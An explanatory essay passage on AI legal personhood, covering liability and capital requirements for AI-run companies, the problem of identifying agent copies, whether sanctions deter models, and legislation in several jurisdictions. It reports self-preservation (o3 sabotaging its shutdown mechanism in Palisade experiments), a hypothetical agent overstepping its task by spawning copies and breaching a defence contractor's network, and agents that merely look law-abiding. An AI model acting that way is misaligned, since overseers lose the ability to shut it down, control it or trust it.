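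Zucca's other concern is that many entities will run on the same model. If one defect caused a $19,000 loss in each of the 100 sales, the total would be $1.9 million, and the buyers would have only $500,000 to share under either arrangement. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but Zucca says it bears only a small fraction of the harm under current rules.

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corp owners limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to register. They argue that owners would still lose their investment, and that courts can already hold owners liable for abusing a company's separate status. They would accept wider liability if experience showed a need. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also proposes limited liability as an incentive to register, and would let courts remove it.

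Anyone can already form a thinly funded company to limit their liability, but AI personhood could make this cheap enough to do for a single sale. A capital requirement should therefore apply to everything one owner runs, taken together, so that owners can't gain by splitting a business. Someone harmed by a defect in a shared model would still need to bring a claim against the model's provider.

### Which copy is the person?

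Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks Claude to improve a home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and some of these programs shut down when they finish. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the programs had connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Investigators can't agree on how many agents were involved or which one was responsible.

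The A-corp avoids the question by making the company responsible for every action that carries its certificate, whichever copy took it, which is enough for a creditor seeking payment. Arbel and colleagues also predict that companies whose agents have conflicting goals will waste their money and fail, leaving companies that behave like a single consistent agent. This may happen eventually, but a fraudulent company can still collect a payment before it fails.

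Hoel and Aguirre (2026) conclude the opposite in *The Rights Monster*. They argue that today's systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that working in swarms makes them even less suited to human-style personhood. They want humans to stay in control of any company that uses AI.

### Would sanctions change what a model does?

Seizing an agent's money compensates the victim, but it may not make the agent behave better. Kolt gives three reasons for doubt: developers may not want to build agents that respond to sanctions, people may be unable to disable very capable agents, and an agent's motives may differ too much from a human's for punishment to deter it.

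Palisade Research experiments cited by Arbel and colleagues show that some models do react to the prospect of shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when researchers told them no other copy existed. But these models evaded the threat, which is not what a court wants from a defendant. The results also don't show whether a model would take more care to avoid a fine. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, lost sales barely changed what the selling agents wrote until the software reminded them to reconsider their conduct.

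*Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents and designing the agents to obey them. Such an agent would follow the law even if it expected no punishment. It wouldn't need property or a right to sue, so a legislature could impose the duties alone. Kolt sees the attraction but doubts that anyone could distinguish an agent that accepts the law from one that has learned to look obedient.

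Until there is better evidence that sanctions work on software, its human owners should stay liable.

### What legislators have done

Several US states already rule out AI personhood. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) did so in laws that also cover animals and natural features such as rivers. In September 2026, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

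The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but by 2020 it had rejected legal personality for AI. In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, published a discussion paper that raised the option again. The Commission noted that personhood might fill gaps where no human is liable, but that developers might also use it to escape liability. It made no recommendation.

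Argentina and Delaware moved in the other direction in 2026. Hadfield and colleagues reported in August that Argentina's Congress was considering President Javier Milei's proposal for companies owned by humans and operated by AI agents. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) expects states to recognise a legal personality that another state has granted, so other countries may have to deal with the result if Argentina adopts the proposal.

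Delaware has proposed a supervised pilot of an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). It would need only one human (Cawley, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, 2026). On 26 October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The proposal was still under discussion in mid-November, when Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, identified transparency as a major open question.

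Someone with a claim against a company run by software mainly needs to know who owns the company and how much money it must keep. Utah's ban on legal personhood for AI probably wouldn't stop such a company from trading there, because the legal person would be the company, not the software.
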